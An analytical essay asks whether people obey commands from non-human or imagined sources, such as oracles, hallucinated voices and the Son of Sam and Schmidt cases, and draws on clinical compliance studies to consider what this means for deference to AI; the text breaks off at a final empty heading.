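# Do people follow directions from non-human or imagined sources, and what does that imply for deference to AI?

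## What it means to follow a direction, and where one can come from

People sometimes act on instructions that no other person gave them. Some patients with psychosis hear voices that tell them to do things, and some of them comply. Greek cities consulted oracles before going to war. David Berkowitz, who shot strangers in New York in the 1970s, claimed that a dog had ordered him to kill. People now also take instructions from machines: drivers turn where a navigation system directs them, and patients ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor. An argument that joins the old cases to the new ones runs as follows:

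1. Some people have obeyed sources that were not human, or not real.
2. So people need little from a source before they will obey it.
3. So people will defer readily to artificial intelligence (AI).

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar argument at Davos in January 2026. In Digital Watch's transcript, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he asks his audience to suppose that AI systems found a religion and win millions of believers. He thinks this should not sound far-fetched, because almost all earlier religions claimed a non-human origin. His point is hard to fault as a claim about what could happen, but the numbered argument needs much more support. It generalizes from some people to people in general and moves from obeying to deferring. It also groups a voice in someone's head with a piece of software because neither is human.

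### Commands, advice and deference

A direction is any message telling someone what to do. A note on the fridge reading "buy milk" is a direction, though it could be an order or a suggestion. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes complained that people confuse commands with counsel because both use the words "do this". He wrote that someone giving a command expects it to be followed for no reason beyond his own will, while someone giving counsel bases his reasons on the hearer's benefit. He classed the scriptural direction "Honour thy parents" as a command and "Repent, and be baptized" as counsel, since the person who repents benefits. Hobbes also held that commands always aim at the commander's own good. That seems wrong when a parent orders a child out of the road, but the rest of his distinction has lasted.

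A command is a direction that claims to be binding, so that not following it is disobedience. A police officer who tells a driver to pull over has issued one. The philosopher David Owens argues in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that the speaker of a command means to create an obligation simply by communicating that intention. Advice is a direction offered as a reason, which the hearer is free to reject, as when a pharmacist suggests taking a tablet with food. A patient may have a duty to follow medical advice, perhaps because she promised her insurer she would. Owens points out that this duty comes from the promise, and that the doctor has no power to order her to follow the advice.

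Obedience means doing what a command says because it was commanded. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), emphasized that one does the thing "because he tells you to do it". A driver who pulls over because an officer signals is obeying, but one who was already pulling over to answer the phone is not, even though a bystander could not tell them apart.

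Deference means letting a source's judgment replace one's own on a question. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill, gets a different total from the calculator and writes down the calculator's figure has deferred to it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the calculator as an example of a machine that people regularly grant this kind of authority. Deference can be strict or loose. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes the view that an AI system's output should replace the user's own reasons from the view that the user should weigh it alongside them. A radiologist who drops her own reading of an X-ray when the software disagrees has deferred in the strict sense, but if she looks again and counts the software's output as evidence, she has taken advice.

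People can obey a direction without deferring to the judgment behind it, as when a soldier carries out an order he thinks stupid. They can also defer to a judgment without acting on it. In an example from Owens, a doctor convinces a patient that she ought to go to hospital, but fear keeps her at home. Philosophers describe this difference as one between practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, and theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. Evidence that people obey strange commands is about practical authority. People mostly ask AI systems for information and advice, so this evidence bears only indirectly on how they treat the answers.

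### A person, a machine, or nobody

Directions come from three kinds of source. The first is a human, who produced the message and can answer for it. The second is a machine that produces the message, such as a navigation system or a chatbot. The third is an imagined source, which exists only in the mind of the person who reports it. An example is a command hallucination, the clinical term for a voice that tells the hearer to do something when there is no outside sound.

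Actual cases often combine real and imagined elements, so it helps to ask separately who produced the words and who the hearer thinks produced them. At an oracle, a person spoke and the enquirer credited a god. Berkowitz's neighbour did own a dog, but the orders Berkowitz attributed to it were not real. A chatbot user who comes to believe that a spirit is speaking through the program has read text that the program did produce, but has imagined the spirit.

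The content of a hallucinated command comes from the hearer's own mind, so it is likely to draw on what the hearer already fears, wants or broods over, and nobody else can inspect it. A chatbot's text comes from outside, so it can give a user an idea they would never have had, and one faulty system can give that idea to a great many users at once. In those respects a machine could lead people further than a hallucinated voice does. But a machine's output can also be right, and a friend, a doctor or a court can read and check it. Evidence about hallucinated voices does not show which of these differences matters more.

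### Four reasons for doing what a source directs

Suppose someone does as a source directs. There are at least four reasons why, and they lead to different expectations about AI.

The hearer may think the source has the right to command. Owens's example is a soldier whose officer orders him to confiscate a car. The soldier's reason to obey comes from who gave the order, whether or not taking the car is a good idea, so philosophers call it content-independent. Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher whose account most others start from, added that such an order also excludes competing reasons, so the soldier is not supposed to weigh the motorist's inconvenience at all. Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give electric shocks, are the best-known attempt to study this kind of obedience. If this is why people follow AI systems, the institution behind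 a system should matter far more than the system's accuracy. A warehouse worker might do whatever the scheduling software displays because the employer has declared that its instructions count as a manager's, but would feel no such duty towards the same software at home.

A hearer may also follow a direction because they think the source knows better. This is the usual reason for accepting a doctor's diagnosis, and the one that applies most easily to AI, since some AI systems outperform human experts. Lange sets out the usual argument for deferring completely, which is that if a source is reliably more accurate than you are, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make the result worse. He rejects full replacement of human judgement, however, partly because users cannot easily see when an AI system has failed. People who defer for this reason should do so more as a system's record improves,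 less after they catch it in a mistake, and only on subjects where it is reliable. But their behaviour depends on how good the source seems, and that impression can be easy to create. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, merely including an explanation may make people trust an AI system's output, even when the explanation is random and unrelated to the output.

People also follow directions out of fear. A bank robber who says "hand over the money" claims no right to it and no superior wisdom. Owens, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, calls this a coercive order, in effect a request with a threat behind it. If fear is the reason, we would expect people to follow an AI system only as far as they believe that it, or someone using it, can hurt them. Users have little to fear from a chatbot they can close at any moment, but workers have more to fear from software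 that can cut their shifts. McHugh (2026), in *When The AI Says To Kill*, asks whether a machine can coerce. Adam Kunz, a scholar of cults and coercion, told her that coercion in law requires intent, which AI cannot at present have. That may decide a lawsuit, but it does not help much in predicting behaviour, because people need only believe that harm will follow to be afraid, and they have feared voices that could not hurt them.

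Finally, the hearer may already have wanted to do the thing, and the source supplies an excuse. Owens describes how an order can relieve a soldier who was hesitating over the car, because the owner's complaints now go to the officer. On his account, a valid command moves responsibility from the person who obeys to the person who commands, though never for an atrocity. He also insists that nobody can command themselves. A person who acts on a hallucinated voice therefore seems to keep the responsibility, however sincerely they feel otherwise. If people were looking to AI for excuses, they would act on output that suited them, rephrase the question when it did not, and ignore the system when rephrasing failed. AI might then change who gets the blame more than what people do, except among those who were wavering.

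Research on hallucinated commands gives some support to this division. *Clinical Correlates of Compliance, Appeasement and Resistance in Command Hallucinations* (Medas and Georgiades, 2026) reviewed 56 studies of people with psychosis. Compliance was associated with giving the voice a higher social rank and feeling obliged to obey it, which fits the right to command. People were also more likely to comply if they believed the voice was all-knowing and well-meaning, or expected bad consequences from disobeying. Anger was associated with compliance too, which might reflect an existing wish to lash out, though that connection is weak. Belief that the voice was all-powerful was associated with compliance in some studies and resistance in others, which doesn't fit a simple account based on power. Most of the studies measured patients only once, so some patients may have come to see the voice as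 an authority because they had obeyed it.

Even so, the pattern is a problem for the claim that people need little from a source before they obey it. A hallucinated voice has no rank, knowledge or means of punishing anyone, but the people who complied often believed it had all three. The claim may therefore be true of what the source actually was, but the pattern doesn't support it as a claim about what the hearers believed the source to be. Whether people will attribute rank, knowledge or the power to punish to AI systems is a separate question, and they may attribute some of these but not others.

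### Why striking cases cannot give a rate

Reported cases can show that "some people" follow such directions, but they can't support the broader claim that "people" do, because they leave out those who heard a command and didn't obey it. Suppose newspapers have reported ten people who heard a command to do something terrible and did it. If 20 people heard such a command, half of them obeyed. If 20,000 people heard one, only one in 2,000 obeyed. The newspapers would carry the same ten stories in both cases, because the police and the press have nothing to record when someone hears an order to push a stranger off a platform and doesn't do it.

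The unseen group could be very large. *The impact of religiosity, anxiety and depression on proneness to auditory hallucinations* estimates that between 4% and 15% of healthy adults hear voices. Many of them never see a psychiatrist, and *A comprehensive review of auditory verbal hallucinations* cites a study in which only a quarter of the people who reported hallucinatory experiences met the criteria for a psychotic disorder. These figures can't simply stand in for the missing number, because they include voices that never give commands. *The "common" experience of voice-hearing and its relationship with shame and guilt* also warns that population surveys do not establish whether such experiences resemble those of diagnosed patients.

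The count of people who obeyed is also incomplete. Someone who obeys a voice telling her to touch every lamp post on the street will not appear in any court record. Well-known cases therefore disproportionately involve violence, and people could obey harmless commands much more often than terrible ones.

Even with all these numbers, we would need a comparison group. Suppose 10 out of 20 people who heard a command to hit someone did so. If 10 out of 20 similar people who heard no command also hit someone, the voice may have made no difference. *Suicide risk in schizophrenia* describes an early controlled study by Hellerstein and colleagues that found no significant difference in suicidal or assaultive acts between patients with and without command hallucinations, although the research as a whole is conflicting.

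Cases involving AI have the same gap. McHugh cites a public database that lists 19 deaths connected to AI use in 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. These cases show that such deaths occur, but we can't calculate a rate from them because the database doesn't count the people who received similar messages from a chatbot and did not act on them.

When researchers can count every direction, they can calculate two measures. The following rate is the share of times people do what a source says. Selectivity is the following rate for right advice minus the following rate for wrong advice. As an example, two invented users each receive 100 pieces of advice from an AI system, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

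| User | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Following rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 94% | 5 points |
| Ben | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76% | 70 points |

Both follow the system most of the time, but Ben catches most of its errors and Ana catches hardly any. Selectivity would be zero for someone who followed everything and for someone who followed nothing. "People will defer readily to AI" could mean that people will have high following rates or that they will have low selectivity, and a high following rate isn't alarming if the advice is nearly always good.

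Neither measure shows why people followed a direction. The following rate also includes people who would have done the same thing unprompted, unless the experimenter asks for their own answer first and then counts how many switch. Measuring selectivity also requires an independent way to tell right directions from wrong ones. There usually is one for a sum or a diagnosis, but not for a voice telling someone to touch a lamp post, so studies of hallucinated commands can at best measure a following rate.

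## The Son of Sam case and other claims of being ordered to kill

David Berkowitz is the usual example of a man who killed because something non-human told him to, but his changing story makes him an awkward one. He later said he had made up the demons behind the orders, and later still said he had been serving the Devil.

### The shootings and the first account

Berkowitz was a postal worker in his early twenties who lived alone in Yonkers, just north of New York City. Between 29 July 1976 and 31 July 1977 he shot 13 people with a .44-calibre revolver, killing five women and one man. Most of the victims were young women or couples in parked cars. According to A&E's *Did 'Son of Sam' David Berkowitz Blame a Dog for His Crimes?* (2026), investigators in 2024 also attributed to him a shooting in April 1976 that the victim survived.

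Berkowitz named two different commanders in letters he wrote before the police caught him. On 17 April 1977, after killing a couple in the Bronx, he left a letter for a police captain, Joseph Borrelli. CBS News' *Son of Sam* quotes him as writing that he did not want to kill any more but "must honor thy father", and that he was the Son of Sam. In the NZ Herald's text of the letter, "Father Sam" commands him to kill. That summer he sent hate letters to a neighbour, Craig Glassman. Time reported that in one of them he told Glassman that "the killings are at your command".

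A parking ticket issued near the last shooting led detectives to his car, and they arrested him on 10 August. Time's *Sam Told Me To Do It... Sam Is the Devil*, published that month, quotes him telling them, "It was a command." He said Sam was at present his neighbour Sam Carr, but was really a man who had lived 6,000 years ago, and was also the Devil. In Berkowitz's account, the orders came from Sam, and Carr's dog only passed them on. The magazine judged that he was clearly crazy and thought it much less likely that he was faking.

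Crime Library, a true-crime website, reports that Berkowitz later claimed Sam had promised him Donna Lauria, the first woman he killed, as a bride when she rose from the dead. He also told psychiatrists that he had given in to the demons hoping they would stop tormenting him. If any of this was sincere, he acted out of fear and for a reward as well as out of respect for Sam's rank.

### What the courts decided

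No court ever ruled on whether Berkowitz believed in the commands. The judges had to decide whether he was fit to stand trial, which depends on whether a defendant can understand the charges and help his lawyers at the time of the trial. Insanity is a separate question about the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crime, so someone who was psychotic when he killed can still be fit for trial a year later.

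Smith's *The "Son of Sam" Trial* gives the fullest account of the dispute. On 30 August 1977 two psychiatrists, Daniel Schwartz and Richard Weidenbacher, reported that Berkowitz understood the killings were crimes, but that paranoid psychosis had left him so "emotionally dead" that he could not help in his own defence. The Brooklyn prosecutor then brought in a third psychiatrist, David Abrahamsen, who concluded after a month of interviews that the demons were "a conscious invention" under Berkowitz's control. In October Justice John Starkey agreed with Abrahamsen and found Berkowitz fit to stand trial, but he withdrew from the case a week later because of remarks he had made to the press.

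His replacement, Joseph Corso, ordered new examinations because months had passed. In *People v. Berkowitz* (1978), Corso closed the second hearing to the public because the psychiatrists would describe things Berkowitz had told them that no jury should hear. This time Schwartz and Weidenbacher reported that Berkowitz had improved with treatment and could take part in his defence. They did not say he had been sane when he killed. Corso's finding that Berkowitz was fit for trial was therefore not a finding that the demons were fake, though people sometimes treat it as one.

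On 8 May 1978 Berkowitz pleaded guilty to all charges, although his lawyers had wanted him to plead insanity. One of the judges asked whether he had made the decision himself or whether the demons had forced him. Time's *Will Son of Sam be paroled?* gives his answer as "I took the plea, but that is what they wanted." Smith reports the opposite, that he insisted on pleading guilty despite the demons' advice. In both accounts he was still talking about demons while giving up the only defence that his claims about them could have supported. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the evidence about his sanity. In June the judges sentenced him to six consecutive terms of 25 years to life.

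### The retraction, and what he said afterwards

In February 1979 Berkowitz called reporters to Attica prison and told them the demon story was a hoax. He gave more detail in letters to Abrahamsen, which the website The People vs. David Berkowitz has published as scans from Columbia University's library. On 17 March, Berkowitz (1980) wrote of his lawyers, "I lied to them about the demons". He said they had asked for the story in full and he had wanted to please them. On 10 April he added that he had told so many lies he could no longer remember which demon had ordered which killing. He knew that his testimony at a trial would not match his early recordings, and he gave this as one reason for pleading guilty. That would explain why he did not use the insanity defence he had invented.

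But Berkowitz had reasons to want people to think him sane. The state had placed him under a conservator, someone with legal control of his affairs, and others had sold his life story without his consent. He was preparing to ask a court to declare him competent. He was also writing to the psychiatrist who had first called the demons an invention and who was working on a book about him. The lawyers he complained about may have encouraged the story, but he had written about Sam's commands four months before he met them.

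The FBI agent Robert Ressler also interviewed Berkowitz three times in 1979. According to Crime Library's *David Berkowitz*, he admitted to Ressler that he had prepared the demon story so that he could claim insanity if the police caught him. He said he shot women because he resented his mother and could not form relationships with women.

Berkowitz has given conflicting accounts of whether he acted alone. He told Abrahamsen on 26 April 1980 that stories of an accomplice were untrue. Yet WNYC's *'Son of Sam' Killer Was Arrested 40 Years Ago This Week* cites news reports from the early 1980s in which a lawyer for two of the victims said Berkowitz had admitted belonging to a murderous cult. According to The Herald Statesman, a Yonkers newspaper, the Queens prosecutor had already reopened the case in 1979 but brought no new charges. In November 1993 Berkowitz made the cult claim himself on the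 television programme *Inside Edition*. According to The Seattle Times' *Son Of Sam Killer* (1993), he said he was present at all the killings but fired the fatal shots at only three of the victims. He named Sam Carr's sons, John and Michael, both dead by then, as two of the other gunmen. Police maintain that he acted alone.

In a 1999 interview with Larry King, which CNN's *Encore Presentation* (2002) rebroadcast, David Berkowitz no longer blamed the dog but still said that something satanic had controlled him and that he had felt like a "brain-washed robot". When King asked about the dog, he said "No, no" and that he would rather not talk about it. King also asked whether he had been hearing from sources outside himself, and he answered, "Not in that psychological way".

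In 2013 Berkowitz gave the criminologist Scott Bonn another version, which Bonn (2017) reports in *From 'Son Of Sam' To 'Son of Hope'*. He said he had no accomplices, never belonged to a cult and never believed the dog was a demon, but did think he was working for Satan. He also said he had retracted the possession story only because Ressler pressured him. That is hard to believe, since he had called in the reporters himself and was still repeating the retraction to Abrahamsen a year later. In 2017 he told CBS News that the shootings were "a break from reality" in which he thought he was appeasing the Devil.

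### Delusion, invention or both

Berkowitz may have had a real delusion that he later denied. The best evidence is his writing from before the arrest. Crime Library also describes messages on his apartment walls, including "Kill for my Master", and dates them to late 1975, well before the first shooting. A plan for an insanity defence would not usually start that early, though the date of the wall writing is less certain than that of the letter to Borrelli. Two psychiatrists who examined him within weeks of the arrest thought he was psychotic. If they were right, he obeyed an imagined source, but one he believed was ancient, powerful and able to reward or torment him. His case would then fit the pattern in clinical studies, where people who comply tend to think highly of the voice.

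Alternatively, Berkowitz may have invented the commands from the start. He said so repeatedly in 1979 and 1980, and Abrahamsen agreed after interviews with Berkowitz, his family and others who knew him, which the Los Angeles Times' *Confessions of Son of Sam* (1985) puts at more than 50 hours. Some people also point to his practical behaviour, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because people with delusions can choose, plan and run away. He told police that he picked victims he found pretty and, as Time reported, that he "ran like hell" afterwards. If he did invent the story, the case shows only that a killer expected the public to blame him less if he had been under orders, and it is no evidence about whether people obey voices.

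A mixture of real belief and invention fits the record best. On this account, Berkowitz really was preoccupied with Satan and believed he had some kind of mission, but he made up or at least embroidered the dog and the ranks of demons. This would explain both his early writings and why the Devil came back into his story after 1979 while the dog did not. The support is not strong, because Berkowitz became a born-again Christian in 1987 and might then have come to blame Satan for his crimes, whatever he had believed at the time. If this account is right, "obedience" describes his behavior badly. He would have been working out for himself what Satan wanted, much as a zealot does, and might never have received a specific order.

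The popular claim that a man killed because a dog told him to is the least supported part of the story.

### When a defendant says God ordered it

Decades before Berkowitz, another New York killer also claimed he had been commanded to kill and later took it back. In September 1913, parts of Anna Aumuller's body turned up in the Hudson River. Hans Schmidt, a Catholic priest, confessed to cutting her throat. He told the doctors who examined him that he had heard the voice of God telling him to kill her as a sacrifice. Two experienced physicians believed him and thought he was insane. Others thought he was faking, and the jury agreed. The court sentenced him to death in February 1914.

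Five months later Schmidt swore to a different story, which Cardozo (1915) sets out in *People v. Schmidt*, his opinion for New York's highest court. Schmidt now said that Aumuller had died during an illegal abortion and that he had cut up the body to hide it. He said he had confessed to murder and pretended to be insane to protect the others involved, expecting to leave an asylum after a short stay. He asked for a new trial. Cardozo refused because Schmidt had known these facts all along and had chosen to gamble on an insanity defence.

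Schmidt's lawyers also argued that the trial judge had explained insanity wrongly, and on this point Cardozo agreed. New York used the test from M'Naghten's Case, an English case of 1843. A defendant escaped liability if a defect of reason kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. The trial judge had told the jury that "wrong" meant against the law of the state. On that definition, a man who believed God had ordered him to kill would still be guilty as long as he knew that murder was illegal.

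Cardozo answered with the example of a devoted mother who kills her baby. She knows what she is doing and knows the law forbids it, but she has an insane delusion that God has appeared to her and ordered the sacrifice. He wrote that it would be "a mockery" to say she knows the act is wrong. He concluded that "wrong" could not always be limited to legal wrong, and lawyers now call the resulting rule the deific decree exception. American judges had used similar examples since at least the 1840s.

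The exception is narrow. Cardozo noted that New York, unlike Massachusetts, did not excuse people merely for feeling driven by an irresistible power, so a defendant could not win by saying that the voice was too strong. The command matters because it can change the hearer's beliefs about right and wrong. Someone who thinks God has ordered a killing may think the killing is right, whereas someone who kills under the delusion that he is avenging an injury can still know that it is wrong. The belief must also come from mental disease, so a member of a sect that teaches human sacrifice is not excused. Of the reasons for following a direction, the one relevant to this exception is the belief that the source has a right to command.

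By that reasoning, a belief that demons had commanded him would not alone have brought Berkowitz within Cardozo's exception, because a man who believes the Devil has ordered a murder has no obvious reason to think that the murder is right. When King asked Berkowitz whether he had thought his actions were right, he said "not right", but that there had seemed to be some kind of plan. An insanity defence might still have succeeded on other grounds.

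The exception gives a guilty defendant a reason to claim a divine command. Schmidt faced execution if the jury thought him sane and a hospital if it did not, and the jury had to decide based on an experience nobody else could check. Cardozo saw the danger but thought courts could leave such fabrications "to the common sense of juries". Schmidt's jury apparently got it right, if his later statement was true. But he made that statement when he was condemned and needed a new story, and it made him guilty of manslaughter rather than murder. Cardozo would not say whether he believed the part about the abortion, though he thought it plausibly explained some of the mysteries in the case. He held Schmidt to his admission that the insanity was a fraud. The governor refused clemency, according to Acker's *Adrift in the Interstices*, and the state executed Schmidt.

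### How psychiatrists look for a feigned voice

*The Line Between Mad and Bad* (Stone, 2005) calls Schmidt's case a cautionary tale for forensic psychiatrists. They have since developed better ways to assess such claims than asking a defendant what God said and judging whether he seems sincere.

One way to detect a faked voice is to compare it with the voices that patients usually describe. Phillip Resnick, an American forensic psychiatrist, has drawn up widely used lists of warning signs. Real voices mostly come and go, so an examiner becomes suspicious of one that never stops. Patients can usually repeat what a voice said, while people who are faking may be vague about it or quote it in stilted language. Patients usually hold delusions that fit what they hear. They also tend to have ways of quieting the voice, such as playing music or talking to someone, which a person who has never heard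 voices may not think to invent. Resnick is also wary of defendants who say they obeyed every command, because patients commonly ignore or resist some.

Beyond the interview, examiners read medical records from before the crime, talk to relatives and ask jail staff how the defendant behaves when he thinks no doctor is watching. They check whether his account stays the same over months. They also look for an ordinary motive, such as money or revenge, and for accomplices, since two people seldom share a hallucination. Formal tests include the Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms, developed by the psychologist Richard Rogers. It includes questions about symptoms that are very rare or hardly ever occur together, and someone who is exaggerating tends to say yes to too many of them.

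None of this shows directly whether a defendant heard a voice. Some patients do have unusual hallucinations, and a defendant can read the same lists that psychiatrists use. A seriously ill person can also invent a particular command, as Berkowitz may have done. His letters from before the arrest count in favour of a real delusion, but he also had trouble keeping track of the demons, which counts against one, although we know about that only from him. Schmidt's claim looks less credible by these standards, because he later said he had accomplices and a practical reason to hide how Aumuller died.

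### A case in which the experts agreed

In May 2003 Deanna Laney, a deeply religious mother in Texas, killed two of her sons with stones and badly injured the third, a toddler, because she believed God had ordered it. She then called emergency services and told them what she had done. According to psychiatric testimony at her trial, she had seen the toddler playing with a spear, then with a rock, then squeezing a frog, and had taken these as signs that she should stab, stone or strangle her children.

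The prosecution and defence experts agreed that she had been psychotic and had not known that the killings were wrong. In April 2004 the jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity, and she went to a state hospital. Hardly any of the warning signs were present. She had no other apparent motive, had no accomplice and did not try to escape. Her case closely resembles that of the mother in Cardozo's example.

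Laney's case is much better evidence than Berkowitz's that people do kill because they believe a non-human source has commanded it. One such case shows that this happens, but not how often. It is also hard to tell whether the command itself caused the killings. Laney's illness turned what she saw, such as a toddler squeezing a frog, into an order, and the same illness may have produced the conviction that her children had to die. If so, she experienced that conviction as a command, and she might have acted on it without any sign. The jury did not have to settle that question, because it only had to decide whether she knew that what she did was wrong.

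## How often people obey hallucinated commands

We know about the Berkowitz, Schmidt and Laney cases because people died. Clinical researchers instead ask patients who hear commands how they responded, so their figures include people who refused.

### How many patients hear commands

Among adult psychiatric patients who hear voices, a median of about 53% hear commands, across studies whose results ranged from 18% to 89%. Medas and Georgiades take this figure from an earlier review, *Command hallucinations and violence* (Shawyer, Mackinnon and colleagues, 2003). It doesn't apply to the general public because it covers only patients who already hear voices.

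Many of the commands are more ordinary than court cases suggest. Kasper, Rogers and Adams (1996), in *Dangerousness and Command Hallucinations*, interviewed 25 hospital patients in Texas who could describe their commands. In the previous month, 20 had heard harmless commands, 12 had heard commands to harm themselves, and 9 had heard commands to harm someone else.

Part of the spread between 18% and 89% is probably due to patients not reporting the commands they hear. *The clinical presentation of command hallucinations in a forensic population* (Rogers, Gillis and colleagues, 1990) found that, among patients in the criminal justice system, about half of those who heard commands had denied them or failed to report them to the staff assessing them. Kasper and colleagues cite a study of outpatients in which 27% had not told their own clinicians. Researchers who rely on case notes will therefore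 miss people they would have identified by asking directly.

### Why the rates of obedience differ so much

The main figures in Medas and Georgiades's review come from *Acting on harmful command hallucinations in psychotic disorders* (Shawyer, Mackinnon and colleagues, 2008). The sample was 75 Australians with psychotic disorders, 50 from community services and 25 from forensic services, which treat offenders. Each person recalled one harmful command and how they had responded to it. Thirty-six (48%) had complied fully, 23 (31%) had complied partly or done something milder to placate the voice, and 16 (21%) had resisted. The question covered no fixed period, such as the past month, and excluded harmless commands.

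Other researchers report quite different figures. In *Command hallucinations, compliance, and risk assessment*, Hersh and Borum (1998) found published compliance rates between 39.2% and 88.5%. SMI Adviser, which provides guidance for clinicians, puts compliance with commands to harm others at 30% to 65%. The table compares Shawyer's result with four others, including results from *The Relationship Between Command Hallucinations and Violence*, a questionnaire study of San Francisco inpatients by McNiel and colleagues (2000), and from a Canadian study that Medas and Georgiades summarise.

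| Study | Who heard the commands | What counted as obeying | Share who obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shawyer and colleagues (2008) | 75 community and forensic patients | Fully carrying out one recalled harmful command | 48% |
| Kasper and colleagues | 25 inpatients | Obeying any command, or a significant part of it, at least once in 30 days | 84% |
| McNiel and colleagues | 31 inpatients told to hurt others | Complying at all in the past year | 74% |
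| Rogers and colleagues | 25 forensic patients | Frequent "unquestioning obedience" | 44% |
| Canadian study in Medas and Georgiades | 82 inpatients told to harm themselves | Complying in the week before admission | 39% |

Most of these studies count people who obeyed, whereas the following rate, as defined earlier, is a share of occasions. The two can differ greatly. A patient who hears five commands a day and obeys one in 50, at random, would hear 150 commands over 30 days and obey about three. The chance that he obeys at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%, and if he does, a study like Kasper's would count him as someone who obeys, even though he ignores about 98% of the commands he hears. Kasper and colleagues wanted to record how often patients obeyed, but the patients were too unwell to give usable estimates.

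The San Francisco answers show the same problem. Of the 23 patients who said they had complied with a voice telling them to hurt people, nine said they had done so "almost never". Counting those nine as not complying lowers the compliance rate from 74% to 45%.

Samples from wards and secure units will also tend to overstate how often people obey, because acting on a dangerous command can lead to being admitted or detained. Self-report could push the figure either way, because patients may be ashamed of what they did, or may want to be admitted, discharged or excused. The figure also depends heavily on the question asked. In another Australian study in the 2026 review, 98 patients said they were able to resist their commands and 32 said they were not, but those who said they could resist may still have obeyed at times.

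### Whether the command makes a difference

Even an exact rate would not show whether the patients would have done the same things without a voice. Kasper and colleagues compared their patients with others on the same wards who had different hallucinations or none, and found no significant difference in aggression or suicidal behaviour. This agrees with the larger study mentioned earlier, Hellerstein and colleagues' *The clinical significance of command hallucinations* (1987). Kasper's groups had only about 30 people each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

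McNiel and colleagues did find a link between hearing commands to hurt others and violence. In the two months before admission, 68% of the patients who heard such commands had been violent or had threatened someone with a lethal weapon, compared with 35% of the other patients. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, drug and alcohol problems, and the wish to make a good impression, but disappeared when they also controlled for other psychotic symptoms, such as paranoia. The illness may have caused both the voices and the violence, as it may have in Laney's case.

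The link with self-harm looks stronger. Medas and Georgiades describe a study comparing 110 patients in forensic care, in which commands to self-harm predicted self-harm. But a person already thinking about suicide may hear those thoughts as a voice, and the study cannot separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the thoughts.

### Small commands and appeasement

Patients generally obey mild commands more often than severe ones. In an early British study summarised by Medas and Georgiades, the psychologists Paul Chadwick and Max Birchwood interviewed 26 people who had heard voices for at least two years. Fourteen of the voices gave only mild commands, and the hearers fully obeyed 13 of these voices, willingly if they thought the voice meant well and reluctantly if they did not. Another 12 voices gave life-threatening commands, which every hearer was resisting at the time of the interviews.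 Ten of those 12 voices also gave mild commands, which all ten hearers obeyed at least occasionally.

*Command Hallucinations and the Prediction of Dangerousness* (Junginger, 1995) rated the danger of the most recent command each of 93 inpatients had heard, and found that patients obeyed less dangerous commands more often. *Command Hallucinations Among Asian Patients with Schizophrenia* (Lee, Chong and colleagues, 2004) similarly found that inpatients in Singapore obeyed non-violent commands more often than violent ones.

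Danger does not always seem to make people less likely to obey. *Predicting compliance with command hallucinations* (Junginger, 1990), an earlier study of 44 patients, found that it made no apparent difference. In Kasper's sample, patients were about as likely to have obeyed a command to harm themselves (11 of 12) as a harmless one (18 of 20), but less likely to have obeyed one to harm somebody else (six of nine). *Acting on Command Hallucinations* (Beck-Sander, Birchwood and Chadwick, 1997) likewise found people more willing to hurt themselves than others. Patients may hold back partly because they think of the victim. Frequency could also exaggerate the contrast between mild and severe commands, since someone who hears trivial orders all day has many more chances to obey one.

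Some people respond to commands with appeasement, which falls between obeying and refusing. In a Norwegian study, a woman whose voices demanded that she throw herself into the sea on a cold winter's day took a cold shower instead, hoping that would be enough. Chadwick and Birchwood thought their patients might similarly be obeying mild commands to appease voices that also commanded something worse.

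Medas and Georgiades report that patients are more likely to appease a voice when the command is dangerous. One study they cite found partial compliance more common with commands to harm others than with commands to self-harm, and found none with harmless commands, where a patient has little reason to bargain. The measured obedience rate also depends on how researchers classify appeasement. In Shawyer's sample, it is 48% if only full compliance counts and 79% if partial compliance is included.

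### What patients believe about the voice

The 56 studies in the review link obedience to many beliefs and circumstances. Belief in the voice's power is among the best supported, since nine of the 11 studies that tested for a link to compliance found one. In one of them, which covered 32 patients who heard harmful commands, those who obeyed thought the voice more powerful than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ in whether they thought it kind or cruel. Another study asked 35 voice hearers to report on their voices repeatedly over nine days. When a voice seemed more dominant than usual, the hearer complied more, though a one-point rise in dominance went with a rise of only 0.16 points in compliance.

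Seventeen studies link compliance with the belief that a voice means well. Many of them measured "engagement", a broader attitude of welcoming the voice, so less is known about obedience than the number suggests. More directly, Shawyer and colleagues found that everyone who had experienced a harmful command as positive had complied with it at least partly. On this evidence, a patient's liking for the voice he hears is no reason for clinicians to worry less about him.

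Compliance also varies with the voice's perceived rank and familiarity. In a study of 32 men in forensic care, those who thought the voice ranked above them were more likely to have acted on its commands to hurt people. Three of four studies found more compliance when patients recognised the voice, for instance as a parent's or a friend's. Patients were consistently more likely to obey voices they took to be God's than other voices, while the results for the Devil's voice were mixed.

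The evidence for the remaining factors is weaker. Among 49 patients, expecting punishment predicted whether they had obeyed their most recent harmful command, but not whether they had complied over the previous 28 days. Anger was associated with compliance in two studies, but in one of them the association was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for impulsivity and belief in the voice's power. The finding that people obey more when they are alone comes from one German study of 31 patients. Some predictors have little to do with what people think of the voice. In Shawyer's sample, the odds of complying were about five times as high among people not taking antipsychotic medication.

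Belief that a voice is all-powerful has been linked to obeying it, but all 13 studies that examined resistance linked the same belief to resisting it. Medas and Georgiades suggest that forensic patients obey powerful voices while other patients resist them, perhaps because those who cannot resist end up in forensic care. That can't be the whole explanation, since they also report that five of the nine studies linking power to obedience included no forensic patients.

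A simpler possibility is that the same people both resist their voices and obey them. The standard questionnaire measures how much patients dislike the voice and try to fight it, so a patient can score high and still sometimes obey. Patients in the British COMMAND trial averaged 21 out of 27 for resistance when they joined, yet 84% had fully carried out at least one severe command in the previous nine months.

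### Birchwood and Chadwick's account

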